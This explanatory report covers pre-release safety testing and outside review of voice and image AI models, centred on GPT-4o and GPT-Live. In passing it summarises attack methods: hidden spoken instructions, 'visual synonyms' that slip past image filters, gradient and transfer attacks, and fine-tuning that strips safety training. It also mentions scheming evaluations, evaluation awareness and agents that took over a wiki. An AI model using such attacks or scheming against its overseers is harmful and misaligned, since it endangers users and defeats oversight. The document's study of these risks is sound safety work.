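# Safety testing and external review of multimodal AI models before release

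## What is tested before a model that sees and hears is released

A multimodal AI model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, audio, images or video. Assistants use these models to answer spoken questions, describe photographs or draw pictures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features like voice and dictation. OpenAI and its competitors test their models for harmful behaviour before release and publish some of the results.

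Much of the safety testing done before release was developed for text. A tester types a dangerous request and checks whether the model refuses. Speech and images make new harms possible, such as copying a person's voice or undressing someone in a photograph. They can also change the right answer to the same question. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who asks a voice assistant how to replace a ceiling light bulb. Step-by-step instructions would suit an adult but endanger the child, and the assistant can tell which of them is asking only from the voice.

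### Three designs of voice assistant

Whether the model can hear that child depends on how engineers built the assistant. The oldest design, called a cascade, links three programs. A speech-to-text program transcribes what the user said, a language model (the kind of model that answers typed questions) writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and according to *DuplexCascade* (2026) most deployed voice systems still do. *TASTE2* (2026) points out that because only text passes between the parts, emotion, speaking rate and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) cannot influence the language model. Accent and background sound can affect it only by causing errors in the transcript. If a caller says "I'm fine" through tears, the language model receives only the words.

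For a safety tester this loss is partly convenient. A language model that never receives the voice cannot guess the speaker's origins from it, and ordinary text tests cover the middle of the chain reasonably well. The transcription needs its own test, since one dropped "not" can turn a warning into permission, and the errors may not fall evenly on all speakers. When Wang and colleagues ran their synthetic clips through Whisper, a common transcription program, they had to discard 9.2 percent of the African-accented English clips for too many wrong words, against 1.4 to 5.3 percent for the varieties of Chinese. (Some of that may be the fault of the speech synthesiser.)

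In the second design, a single network trained end to end takes in sound and produces sound. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, works this way. The network that composes the answer also receives tone, accent and background noise, and generates the voice of the answer. It can therefore infer things about people from how they sound, and it can speak in a voice that nobody chose. Transcripts don't reveal the second problem, so a person or a program has to check the audio.

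A model does not necessarily use everything it receives. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared three openly available speech models with transcript-only counterparts. Each counterpart combined Whisper with the same language model that the speech model used, so that differences in behaviour would come from the handling of sound. One of the three, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its counterpart. When both mislabelled the topic of a news story, they picked the same wrong label 96 percent of the time. Hearing ought to help with recognising emotions in dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, but the three speech models scored between 30 and 44 percent on that task, while a strong transcript-only system scored 52 percent.

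Those are fairly small models, but Wang and colleagues found a related failure in larger ones. Frontier models could usually identify a cue such as a child's voice when asked about it directly, and they responded well when the cue appeared in writing, but they failed to act on the same cue in a recording. Asking a model whether the speaker is a child therefore tests only whether it can recognize the cue. Testing its safety requires keeping the words fixed, changing the speaker or the scene, and judging the answer.

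The newest design is the full-duplex voice model, which listens and speaks at the same time instead of taking turns. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is the best-known example. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* describes a similar system that also takes in video. This system alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of input and producing 200 milliseconds of output, so silences, overlaps and interruptions stay in the model's input. Both systems hand difficult tasks to a background model and keep talking while it works.

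When users can interrupt a voice model and the model can hand work to a second one, testers must also cover timing and the handover. A user can interrupt halfway through a refusal or talk over a warning. Two models with different safety training may produce an answer together, and the result depends on what passes between them. Thinking Machines Lab passes on the whole conversation. If a developer passed on only a text version, the tone of voice would be lost, as it is in a cascade that transcribes speech before processing it. OpenAI ran the evaluations in its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) with the handover switched on, to match the product.

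The label "full-duplex" describes a system's timing, not its architecture. Engineers can make a cascade full-duplex, as *DuplexCascade* does, and *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) counts cascades, single speech-to-speech models and hybrids among the full-duplex systems already in use. To learn what can go wrong, a tester has to find out which signals pass between a system's parts.

### Where the hazards arise

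Some hazards come from the user's input. A user might record or photograph a stranger on a train and ask the assistant who it is. Under the policy in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model was to refuse to name a celebrity from the sound of a random sentence, but to name Abraham Lincoln when anyone recited "four score and seven years ago", because the words themselves identify him. A photograph can also reveal a location. A model may be able to work out the street from a picture taken from a balcony, which is helpful to a tourist but dangerous to a person hiding from a violent ex-partner.

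Ungrounded inference is a claim about a person that the voice or picture cannot support. For example, an employer might play a recording of a job interview and ask how intelligent the applicant is. OpenAI trained its model to refuse that question but to give a hedged answer about the speaker's accent, since a recording does contain evidence about accent. A model can also make ungrounded inferences when no one asks it to judge character. When Wang and colleagues had a male and a female voice read an identical list of qualifications and asked who would make the better chief architect, Qwen3-Omni chose the male voice regardless of which spoke first.

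The last input hazard is a harmful instruction hidden in a picture or recording. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a voicemail in which a second, quieter voice behind the caller tells the assistant to do something else. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of overlapping speech on eight model variants. For every variant, more than 46 percent of the unsafe answers involved hidden instructions that the same model had handled safely when they came alone. In those cases, the overlap itself seems to have got the instruction past the model's training.

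A model's output can also cause harm. Someone could use a model to imitate a daughter's voice and call her parents asking for money. A model can imitate a voice by accident too. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, it saw rare cases in which the model began to speak in the user's own voice. Sexual or violent speech is another concern, because a threat that a user generates and sends to a neighbour, for example, may be more frightening in a convincing voice than in text. With images, the clearest example is someone turning a colleague's holiday photograph into a fake nude.

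Some harms don't show up in any single answer. One is misplaced trust, as when a listener believes the wrong dose of a medicine because a warm, fluent voice read it out. OpenAI's GPT-4o card raised the concern that a human-sounding voice makes ordinary factual errors more persuasive. Another is emotional reliance, a potentially harmful dependence on a model for companionship or support. A widower who talks to the assistant every evening might gradually stop phoning his friends, even though each conversation could pass any test on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card Addendum* describes adding emotional reliance, along with signs of psychosis and mania, to the evaluations the company runs before every release.

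### From early snapshot to release

Developers usually work in much the same order, though the details differ. Speaker identification is one hazard that illustrates this order.

Before testing begins, staff list the possible risks, such as that a model which receives voices might recognise them. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a framework from a coalition of companies, charities and universities, puts this step in the research stage. It also treats adding a new modality to an existing model as a significant update, for which the developer should revisit the earlier steps.

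The next step is red teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour from the model. They work on a snapshot, a version of the model saved during development, which may differ from the version that users get. A red teamer might play clips of politicians and then of private individuals, asking the model to identify them, and then ask it to "guess" who they are instead. Red teaming is good at finding failures that nobody had listed, but it is a poor way to measure how common they are.

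Developers turn the findings into evaluations, which are repeatable tests that score a model on a fixed set of inputs. The set might contain several hundred clips, some of which the model should identify and some of which it should refuse to identify. Testers often make the audio by running old text tests through a speech synthesiser. This takes little effort, but it relies on transfer, the extent to which safe behaviour learned or measured in text also holds in speech or images. A score can also mislead because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

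The developer then adds safeguards and runs the tests again. The released version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker 98 percent of the time, up from 83 percent in an early version, and correctly answered the permitted questions 83 percent of the time, up from 70 percent. Both measures matter because a model that refused every request would score perfectly on refusals.

After testing, someone must decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews launches under the company's Preparedness Framework, which in 2026 tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The framework does not track copied voices or emotional reliance, so the company must use its wider judgement for most of the hazards above. A developer can also release a model in stages, adding users or features step by step while watching for problems.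 A more demanding approach would be to require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a published report on the risks, tests and safeguards of the model and the product around it. Testing continues after release as monitoring. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that it needs both offline evaluations and monitoring because the evaluations concentrate on conversations near the worst case, while measuring live use shows how common a problem is and how users' behaviour shifts.

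### Safeguards in the model and around it

Model-level and system-level safeguards need separate tests. A model-level safeguard is safe behaviour trained into the model, such as declining to name a speaker. A system-level safeguard is protection built around the model. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used a classifier, a small program that sorts inputs into categories, to monitor the outgoing audio and cut it off if the voice was not an approved one. Another classifier checked transcripts for harmful language.

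Testing the finished product can hide weaknesses in the model that reappear when someone offers it without the filter. Testing the model alone can reveal those weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often the filter would have intervened. Multiplying the failure rates from separate tests of each layer can also be misleading. In an invented example, a model gives in to 10 of 100 harmful requests, and a filter misses one in five typical harmful answers. Multiplication predicts 2 failures per 100 requests. But the 10 requests that got past the model are probably better disguised, and if the filter misses 6 of the resulting answers, the real figure is 6. A filter that reads transcripts also can't detect tone, and neither can a cascade, so a threat in harmless words may pass both.

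Readers of test results need to know whether the model was tested alone or with the product's system-level safeguards. The red teamers for GPT-Live, for instance, worked without those safeguards, so their findings help assess the model's training but not the product.

### Who does the testing

Outsiders take part as either external red teamers or independent assessors. External red teamers are people whom the developer invites to do red teaming, usually on its terms. An independent assessor is an outside organisation that reaches and reports its own judgement of a model or its safeguards. The GPT-4o card describes both, in separate chapters. More than 100 external red teamers probed successive snapshots of the model, mostly through OpenAI's internal tool, and OpenAI decided how to interpret their findings. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do unaided, ran its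 own suite of 86 tasks and published its own report. A red teamer may know more about voices or fraud than an assessor, but if the red teamer thinks the model is unfit for release, the public may never find out.

An independent evaluation may also leave some risks untested. METR evaluated GPT-4o after the release of the text version, using software, research and computer-use tasks that did not test whether the voice was safe.

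### Adequate for what?

A model and the product around it keep changing, so it is not enough to ask whether the model "passed". OpenAI (2026) generally treats the safety results of its model GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model run with more computation, and tests the Pro setting separately where it judges that the difference could matter. This is a sensible way to limit testing if the judgement is right. GPT-Live has changed even faster. In ChatGPT it spoke only in predefined voices, but by September 2026 OpenAI was offering it to outside developers with custom voices and a telephone connection, according to the company's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. On 19 November a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, opened to developers for use in their own websites, apps and customer service systems, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務*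 (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 自由時報.

Whether a set of tests is adequate depends on the decision it informs, the version of the model and who will use it. Evidence that would justify a trial with a few thousand adult subscribers might be far from sufficient for a company's helpline. A person who calls a helpline has not chosen to talk to an AI model, may be old, upset or a child, and has no settings to adjust.

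## The developers' case: internal tests, invited testers and staged release

The companies that build multimodal models have a working answer to how much testing is enough. Their staff test the model throughout its development, and invited outsiders look for faults the staff missed. Layers of safeguards then cover faults that training did not remove, and a gradual release reveals the rest while few people are using the product. Only the developer can run some of the most informative safety tests, which is a reason not to dismiss this approach as a company assessing itself.

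OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o could help someone create a biological threat. Refusals would have hidden how much help the model could give, so OpenAI trained a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly. It randomly assigned experts and novices to work with that version, with ordinary GPT-4o or with the internet, and rated the risk as low. An outside tester with access only to the finished product would have spent much of the test measuring refusals.

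Developers also have better material for tests. For GPT-Live, OpenAI built one set of evaluations from recordings of voice chats that users had agreed to share, choosing cases that its earlier voice models had not handled well. Few outsiders could collect such recordings. Developers also know what has changed since the last model. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that internal teams usually choose the first areas to test because they see the early results and know which abilities to expect.

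### What invited testers add

Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for also bringing in outsiders. First, outsiders find risks that nobody had listed, such as GPT-4o sometimes switching to an imitation of the user's voice. Second, they attack the safeguards. Red teamers working on DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, got sexually explicit pictures past its defences with "visual synonyms". These are innocent words for things that look like forbidden ones, such as "red liquid" for blood. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system. Third, outsiders may know things that the company's staff do not, for example about a region's politics or laboratory work. Fourth, independent experts should make the results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

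That last reason is the weakest. OpenAI picks the outsiders, writes their instructions and chooses which version of the model they see. Its staff then decide whether a troubling answer breaks company policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one.

Choosing which version to test involves a trade-off. Testing an early snapshot without safeguards can reveal the model's raw abilities, but its faults may be gone by launch. A late snapshot behaves more like the product, though it may lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live service. Of the kinds of access that Ahmad and colleagues compare, only the released product fully represents what users get, and by then users already have it. The best argument for staged release is that some of the evidence does not exist until people use the product.

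Human red teaming is expensive, so developers try to reuse its findings. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the ones red teamers had written. It then checked automatically whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator refused or rewrote the bad ones. Microsoft used examples from its weekly red-teaming sprints to build large-scale measurements, according to a case study published by the Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Microsoft did not treat the sprints as a substitute for those measurements.

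Programs can also carry out some of the attacks. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), automated attackers have tended either to repeat known attacks or to invent new ones that fail. OpenAI therefore trained an attacking model by rewarding it for attacks that succeed and differ from earlier attempts.

### Four phases of red teaming on GPT-4o

GPT-4o is an old model now, but it is still the best-documented case of a developer testing a voice model in this way. OpenAI had more than 100 external red teamers test it in four phases from early March to late June 2024. The testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them.

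| Phase | Red teamers | State of the model | Inputs | Outputs | Conversations | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early snapshots, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges | Internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Snapshots with early safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single and multiple exchanges | Internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Later snapshots and release candidates, with improved safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Multiple exchanges | Internal tool |
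| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Multiple exchanges in real time | iPhone app |

The places add up to 170, so some people presumably took part more than once. OpenAI asked them to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and attack the safeguards while the company was building them. The subjects included erotic content, fraud and working out where someone is.

Only the 65 people in the last phase used the app that the public would use, with live conversation and video. Some faults are much more likely to appear under those conditions. In the web version of its card, OpenAI links some cases of voice copying to very short, often inaudible messages, which the app tends to pick up when a user coughs or uses hands-free mode while driving. Testers who submit one clean recording at a time would rarely produce such messages.

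### From findings to safeguards

In one recording that OpenAI published, the model shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice like the red teamer's. OpenAI responded by training the model on examples that used only the approved voices and by building the classifier that cuts off any other voice. In OpenAI's tests on English conversations, the classifier caught every real deviation (a recall of 1.0), and about 4 in every 100 of its alarms were false (a precision of 0.96).

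The figures for other languages were almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.95, but OpenAI warned that the system might still cut off more conversations than necessary when people were not speaking English. The company had learned of differences between languages from the red teamers' recordings, which supports inviting testers who speak 45 languages between them. It also tested the model itself with 27 voices from a wide range of countries and found no difference in safety behaviour, though all 27 spoke English.

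A perfect recall score is good evidence that the classifier works on the kinds of clips in the test, which included other preset voices, human voices and cases where the model had copied someone's voice. But the model could still copy people. OpenAI described this as a weakness of the model and relied on the classifier to end the conversation when it happened, so the protection depends on the classifier running wherever the model runs. OpenAI addressed this in its later announcement of the Realtime API, which let other companies build on the same voice model. It kept the same audio safeguards and had its network of red teamers test the service before launch.

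OpenAI also put filters around the model for music and for harmful language, but it listed no safeguard except training for requests to identify a speaker or describe a speaker's traits. After that training, the model correctly refused to identify a speaker 98 percent of the time. For traits, OpenAI used one score to cover both refusing ungrounded inferences, such as a guess at religion or criminal history, and answering cautiously about accent or nationality. Accuracy across both rose from 60 to 84 percent, which is a large improvement, but the combined score does not show which kind of error made up the remaining 16 percent. A model that tells an employer an applicant sounds like a criminal is much worse than one that declines to discuss accents.

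Red teamers also got the model to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories aloud, and they worried that an emotional voice would make such claims more persuasive. OpenAI tested how persuasive the model's voice was on political opinions, using more than 3,800 participants in US states where the Senate race was not close. Participants either listened to an audio clip or had a conversation, with the voice coming from GPT-4o or a person, and researchers measured the change in their stated party preference. GPT-4o's clips had 78 percent of the effect of human clips. Its conversations had 65 percent of the effect of human conversations, shifting preferences by 5.7 percent compared with 8.9 percent. A week later, the effect of the model's conversations had fallen to 0.8 percent, and the effect of its clips had fallen to slightly below zero.

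Voice was a low risk by the thresholds OpenAI had set before the study. Text was marginally higher, at medium, because the model's written arguments and chats beat professional writers in 3 of 12 comparisons. The voice result is decent evidence that GPT-4o's voice was not unusually good at changing political opinions. It is weaker evidence about fraud, because hearing a stranger argue for a party is very different from hearing what sounds like one's daughter asking for bail money. The study also compared one machine conversation with one human conversation, whereas a campaign could run thousands of machine conversations at once.

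OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then covered four catastrophic risks, and the company tested only one of them, persuasion, in audio. It tested cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and GPT-4o's ability to act on its own in text. OpenAI judged that voice did not meaningfully add to these risks. This is reasonable for hacking, which mostly produces code, and GPT-4o was not close to dangerous at it. Given ten attempts at each task, the model solved 19 percent of high-school-level hacking challenges and none at college level. The argument is weaker for biology, because spoken guidance might help someone whose hands are busy at a laboratory bench, and a text-only test cannot measure how much.

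### What OpenAI released, and when

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, including to users with free accounts. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) explained that this first release accepted text and images but produced only text. OpenAI planned to add speech over the following weeks and months, once it had finished the necessary safety, usability and infrastructure work. More than 70 outside experts had tested the model by launch. The first two phases of red teaming included at most 40 testers, so the third had presumably begun, but red teaming would continue for about six more weeks.

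In late June OpenAI postponed the first voice trial by a month. According to 9to5Google's *ChatGPT’s upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed* (2024), the company wanted to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content and to prepare its servers for millions of users. A few people received the feature by accident. *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* (Willison, 2024) describes a recording in which it told one of them a spooky story with thunder sounds. The trial began on 30 July with a small number of paying subscribers (Axios, 2024), and OpenAI planned to include all paying subscribers by autumn. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, nine days into the trial.

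OpenAI's defence of this order is fairly strong for voice. The new hazards came mainly from speech, and the company held speech back until a month after external red teaming had ended, then released it to a small group first. Text and images were more familiar because OpenAI had already tested and released GPT-4 and a version that accepted images, and it found no additional risks from text or images in the new model. The delay in June also suggests that the company was prepared to miss its own date, although safety was only one of the reasons.

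The objection is that part of the product was public before the review had ended. Holding back the voice only partly answers this, because two of the late checks covered abilities that people had been able to use since the text release in May. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its GPT-4o evaluation to 7 August, twelve weeks after launch. Apollo Research, another independent organisation, also tested the model after the text release, to see whether it was capable of scheming, meaning gaming the people who oversee it in order to reach a goal. METR saw no significant increase over GPT-4 in the abilities it measured, and Apollo thought catastrophic scheming unlikely. But OpenAI did not have these findings when it decided to release the model, and if they had been alarming, it would have had to withdraw a product from the public.

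OpenAI had finished its own catastrophic-risk tests by then, but perhaps only just. It updated its risk scorecard on 8 May, five days before the launch. In July, a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal described employees' complaints that the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had fitted the tests into a single week, which was long enough to complete them, according to Barrett Media's *OpenAI Employees Believe Company Rushed Safety Protocol on GPT4-Omni* (2024). Both accounts could be true, because a team can run every test on its list in a week and still have no time to follow up a strange result. A fixed launch date also puts pressure on whoever interprets borderline results.

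### What a gradual release can catch

When the voice trial began, OpenAI knew of several faults that it had not fully fixed. It reported anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and poor recordings made the model behave less safely, and that interrupting the model could do the same. In the web version, it added that its measures against erotic and violent speech did not cover screams, gunshots or other nonverbal sounds. For the trial, it took extra precautions, such as instructing the model not to sing, which reduced the chance of copyright problems.

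Releasing a product with known faults to a small group is defensible if the developer can learn from the trial and act before the group grows. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. A hundred testers will probably never see it, but 10,000 users could easily run into it several times in a couple of months, and the developer could turn the feature off before millions of people had it. More laboratory testing might take years to find the same fault.

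Staged release works best for faults that the developer can see, such as a copied voice, which the classifier detects as it happens. It works badly for harm to people who do not use the product. If a subscriber managed to imitate a stranger's relative on the telephone, the person who lost money would have no reason to contact OpenAI and might never learn that a model was involved. A trial of a few weeks is also too short to reveal emotional reliance that takes months to develop. The first users of GPT-4o's voice were paying subscribers, who may have little in common with the people who call a helpline.

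### The same approach in 2026

OpenAI has since moved some of its testing earlier. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in 2025. For GPT-Live, internal and external red teamers began with a version that had no safety training and did two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. The early results helped OpenAI decide to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, since the model already behaved acceptably when testers tried to make it clone or impersonate voices. Besides cutting the sound, the safeguards around the model can steer an answer while the model is speaking, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help in text or end the conversation.

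OpenAI also staged the two releases differently. In 2024 a small group of subscribers tried the previous voice mode first. In July 2026 OpenAI began rolling out GPT-Live to free and paying users around the world at once, and held back features instead. At launch it did not work with video or screen sharing, and outside developers had to wait for access. A watermark that helps people check whether a recording came from the model arrived on 31 July, three weeks after the launch. OpenAI had two years of experience with the previous voice mode and used it to design the tests, but its users had not had a full-duplex model before, and a small trial is most useful when a product behaves in a new way.

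Developers sometimes hold a whole model back. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying its Astra model while it strengthened its security. Anthropic, which had just disclosed an incident of its own, told reporters that the field needed stronger shared standards for building and securing the environments where models are tested. In saying so, Anthropic admitted that each company's private arrangements are not good enough, at least for security during testing.

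Ahmad and colleagues had written in 2024 that red teaming also needs "externally specified thresholds" and some form of accountability for the risks it uncovers. For GPT-4o, OpenAI set thresholds for the persuasion study in advance, but it gave no pass mark for questions about a speaker's traits, on which the model scored 84 percent, so people outside the company can't tell whether a score of 74 percent would have stopped the release.

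## The case for independent assessors

A published pass mark would not satisfy advocates of independent assessment, because the developer would still choose, run and mark the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. It also describes how even honest members of a close-knit team tend to keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away, so they can miss a fault that an outsider would notice.

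When a company invites outsiders to red team its model, it still judges the results itself, and a confidentiality agreement may stop a red teamer who disagrees from saying so in public. Even when an outsider makes the judgement, it isn't automatically independent. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

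### What independence consists of

Whoever chooses the questions largely decides what an assessment can find. If a developer asks an assessor to check only whether a model helps people make biological weapons, even a good assessor's report won't show whether the model can copy people's voices. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, and to widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected.

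Assessors need more time to test speech than text. In three weeks, an assessor can run thousands of typed prompts, but recruiting speakers of different ages and accents, getting their consent and recording them could take most of that time.

Payment is harder to arrange well. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some decline. Brundage and colleagues think separating payment from results is necessary but insufficient, because an assessor who hopes for another contract, or for access to the next model, still has a reason to be lenient. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees is considered a threat to the firm's independence. There are so few leading AI developers that a specialist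 auditor might struggle to stay below that level. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require a cooling-off period for people who move between the auditor and the company. They also want someone other than the audited company to pay, and hoped for progress on this by the end of 2026.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 also require assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing research. The company's confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that is not public on the proposed publication date. If an assessor recorded one version copying a user's voice and OpenAI then launched a different version, the assessor would still need permission to release the recording. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy. Assessors including METR and Apollo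 Research have published reports after going through it, but readers have no way of knowing whether OpenAI has refused to approve others.

### How much an assessor can learn from the outside

The remaining part of independence is access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds. With black-box access, an assessor can only send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access lets the assessor examine the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and retrain it. Grey-box access lies in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as its training data, documents and internal results.

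They object to black-box testing mainly because a model has far too many possible inputs to try, so testing can reveal faults but can't prove that there are none. A black-box assessor also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a voice assistant never produces a stranger's voice, for example, the assessor can't tell whether the model declined to imitate it or a filter cut off the sound. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

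The advantage of white-box access is easiest to see with images. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a small change to a photograph could make a model ignore its rules. The model's gradients show how changing each pixel would raise or lower the chance of a forbidden answer. The assessor adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise that chance, recalculates and repeats, often ending with a picture that looks ordinary to a person. Without gradients, the assessor has to estimate how to adjust the pixels from a great many queries. Text is harder to attack this way because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Sound can, so the method should also work on recordings.

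An outsider can sometimes get around the lack of access by building an attack on an openly available model and trying it on a closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. However, it finds only the weaknesses that the open and closed models share.

Retraining a model tests whether its developer has removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model not to use it. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, retraining on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. If the same is true of voice copying, anyone able to retrain a model that refuses to imitate people could turn it into a voice-cloning tool.

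Casper and colleagues also hope that assessors could examine a model's internal activity for evidence of bias. Their example is a chatbot that panders to its users' politics. If nothing inside the model distinguished conservatives from liberals, that would be better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. The same method would rarely clear a voice model of treating men and women differently, because a model that receives the sound of a voice will almost certainly represent the speaker's sex somewhere. An assessor would have to show that this information did not affect the answer, which is much harder.

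Outside-the-box access, which includes access to training data and internal test results, would help sooner. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Anyone assessing an image generator would want to know whether its training data contained such pictures. Internal test results would also show an assessor which languages or voices the developer had neglected.

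Black-box access is more limited, but it is still worth insisting on. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum that any auditor needs, since it provides concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves. Insisting on this minimum does not conflict with wanting more access. For a voice product, though, the evidence is only as good as the match between the tested system and the one people use.

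### Protection for people nobody invited

Some researchers test AI models without asking the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers' terms of service discourage this work, because a researcher who probes a model's safeguards risks a lawsuit or a suspended account. The paper calls on developers to offer a "safe harbour", a commitment to protect good-faith safety research from both risks. Without one, a researcher checking whether an image generator will undress a photograph of herself might send hundreds of requests that look like abuse and lose her account before she finishes.

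*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for the flaws researchers find, disclosure programmes modelled on the rewards that software companies pay for security bugs, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected. Sharing the reports matters because a trick that works on one company's voice model may well work on another's.

Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, provided that researchers follow good practice and injured people still have someone to hold liable. However, a developer's promise can't protect a tester from the criminal law, such as when a test would produce sexual images of children.

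A recent episode shows why uninvited research is worth protecting. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, reported about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI's AI agents had written to the site, and the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The researchers relied on public traces, so they did not need the company's permission to publish. A voice model leaves fewer public traces because most of its output is in private conversations and telephone calls.

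### Audits in four grades

Brundage, who leads the AVERI institute, and colleagues propose audits at four "AI Assurance Levels". The level shows readers how much the auditor checked and how much they took on trust. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | Estimated cost | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; limited internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment |
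| 2 | Months or longer | Some model internals; safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

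In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was the highest anyone had achieved. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time.

An auditor at level 2 would repeat some of the developer's own tests, which would be a large improvement for anyone reading about voice safety. For instance, someone outside OpenAI could rerun the GPT-4o test on speakers' traits and count insulting guesses and needless refusals separately.

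Because products can change after an audit, the proposal would also attach to each finding the conditions it depends on. The finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held. For example, a finding that depended on GPT-Live speaking only in preset voices would have lapsed when OpenAI began to offer custom ones.

In principle, the audits would cover fraud, sexual images made without consent and emotional dependence, along with weapons and hacking. But the levels describe an auditor's access and effort, so a company could pass a thorough level 2 audit of its hacking safeguards without anyone listening to its voice model. A buyer who sees "level 2" on a product would need to check what the auditor examined.

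### What assessors have been able to do so far

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared outside testing at eight developers in November 2025, relying partly on the companies' answers to a survey. It recorded no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Google DeepMind and xAI had used outside testers but did not name them. At Google DeepMind, the testers chose their own methods and could turn off the safety filters, but the company's staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports.

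OpenAI named nine organisations that had tested GPT-5, including government institutes in the United States and Britain. Some of them used a version without safety training. OpenAI said the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks, which seems to conflict with the four weeks that METR had. The outside testers finished after many of OpenAI's employees had begun using the model.

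Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI let evaluators publish their work after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted it. OpenAI did not require approval for tests that evaluators ran independently on the released model, but those findings came too late to affect the release. It also had the final say over which excerpts from evaluators' reports appeared in its system cards. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported more generous terms, with no limit on queries and no approval needed after release. But its evaluator was an academy under a government ministry, so the freedom to publish may mean less than it seems.

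Developers gave METR more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, providing their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote the public report, but the developers approved which non-public information it could include.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

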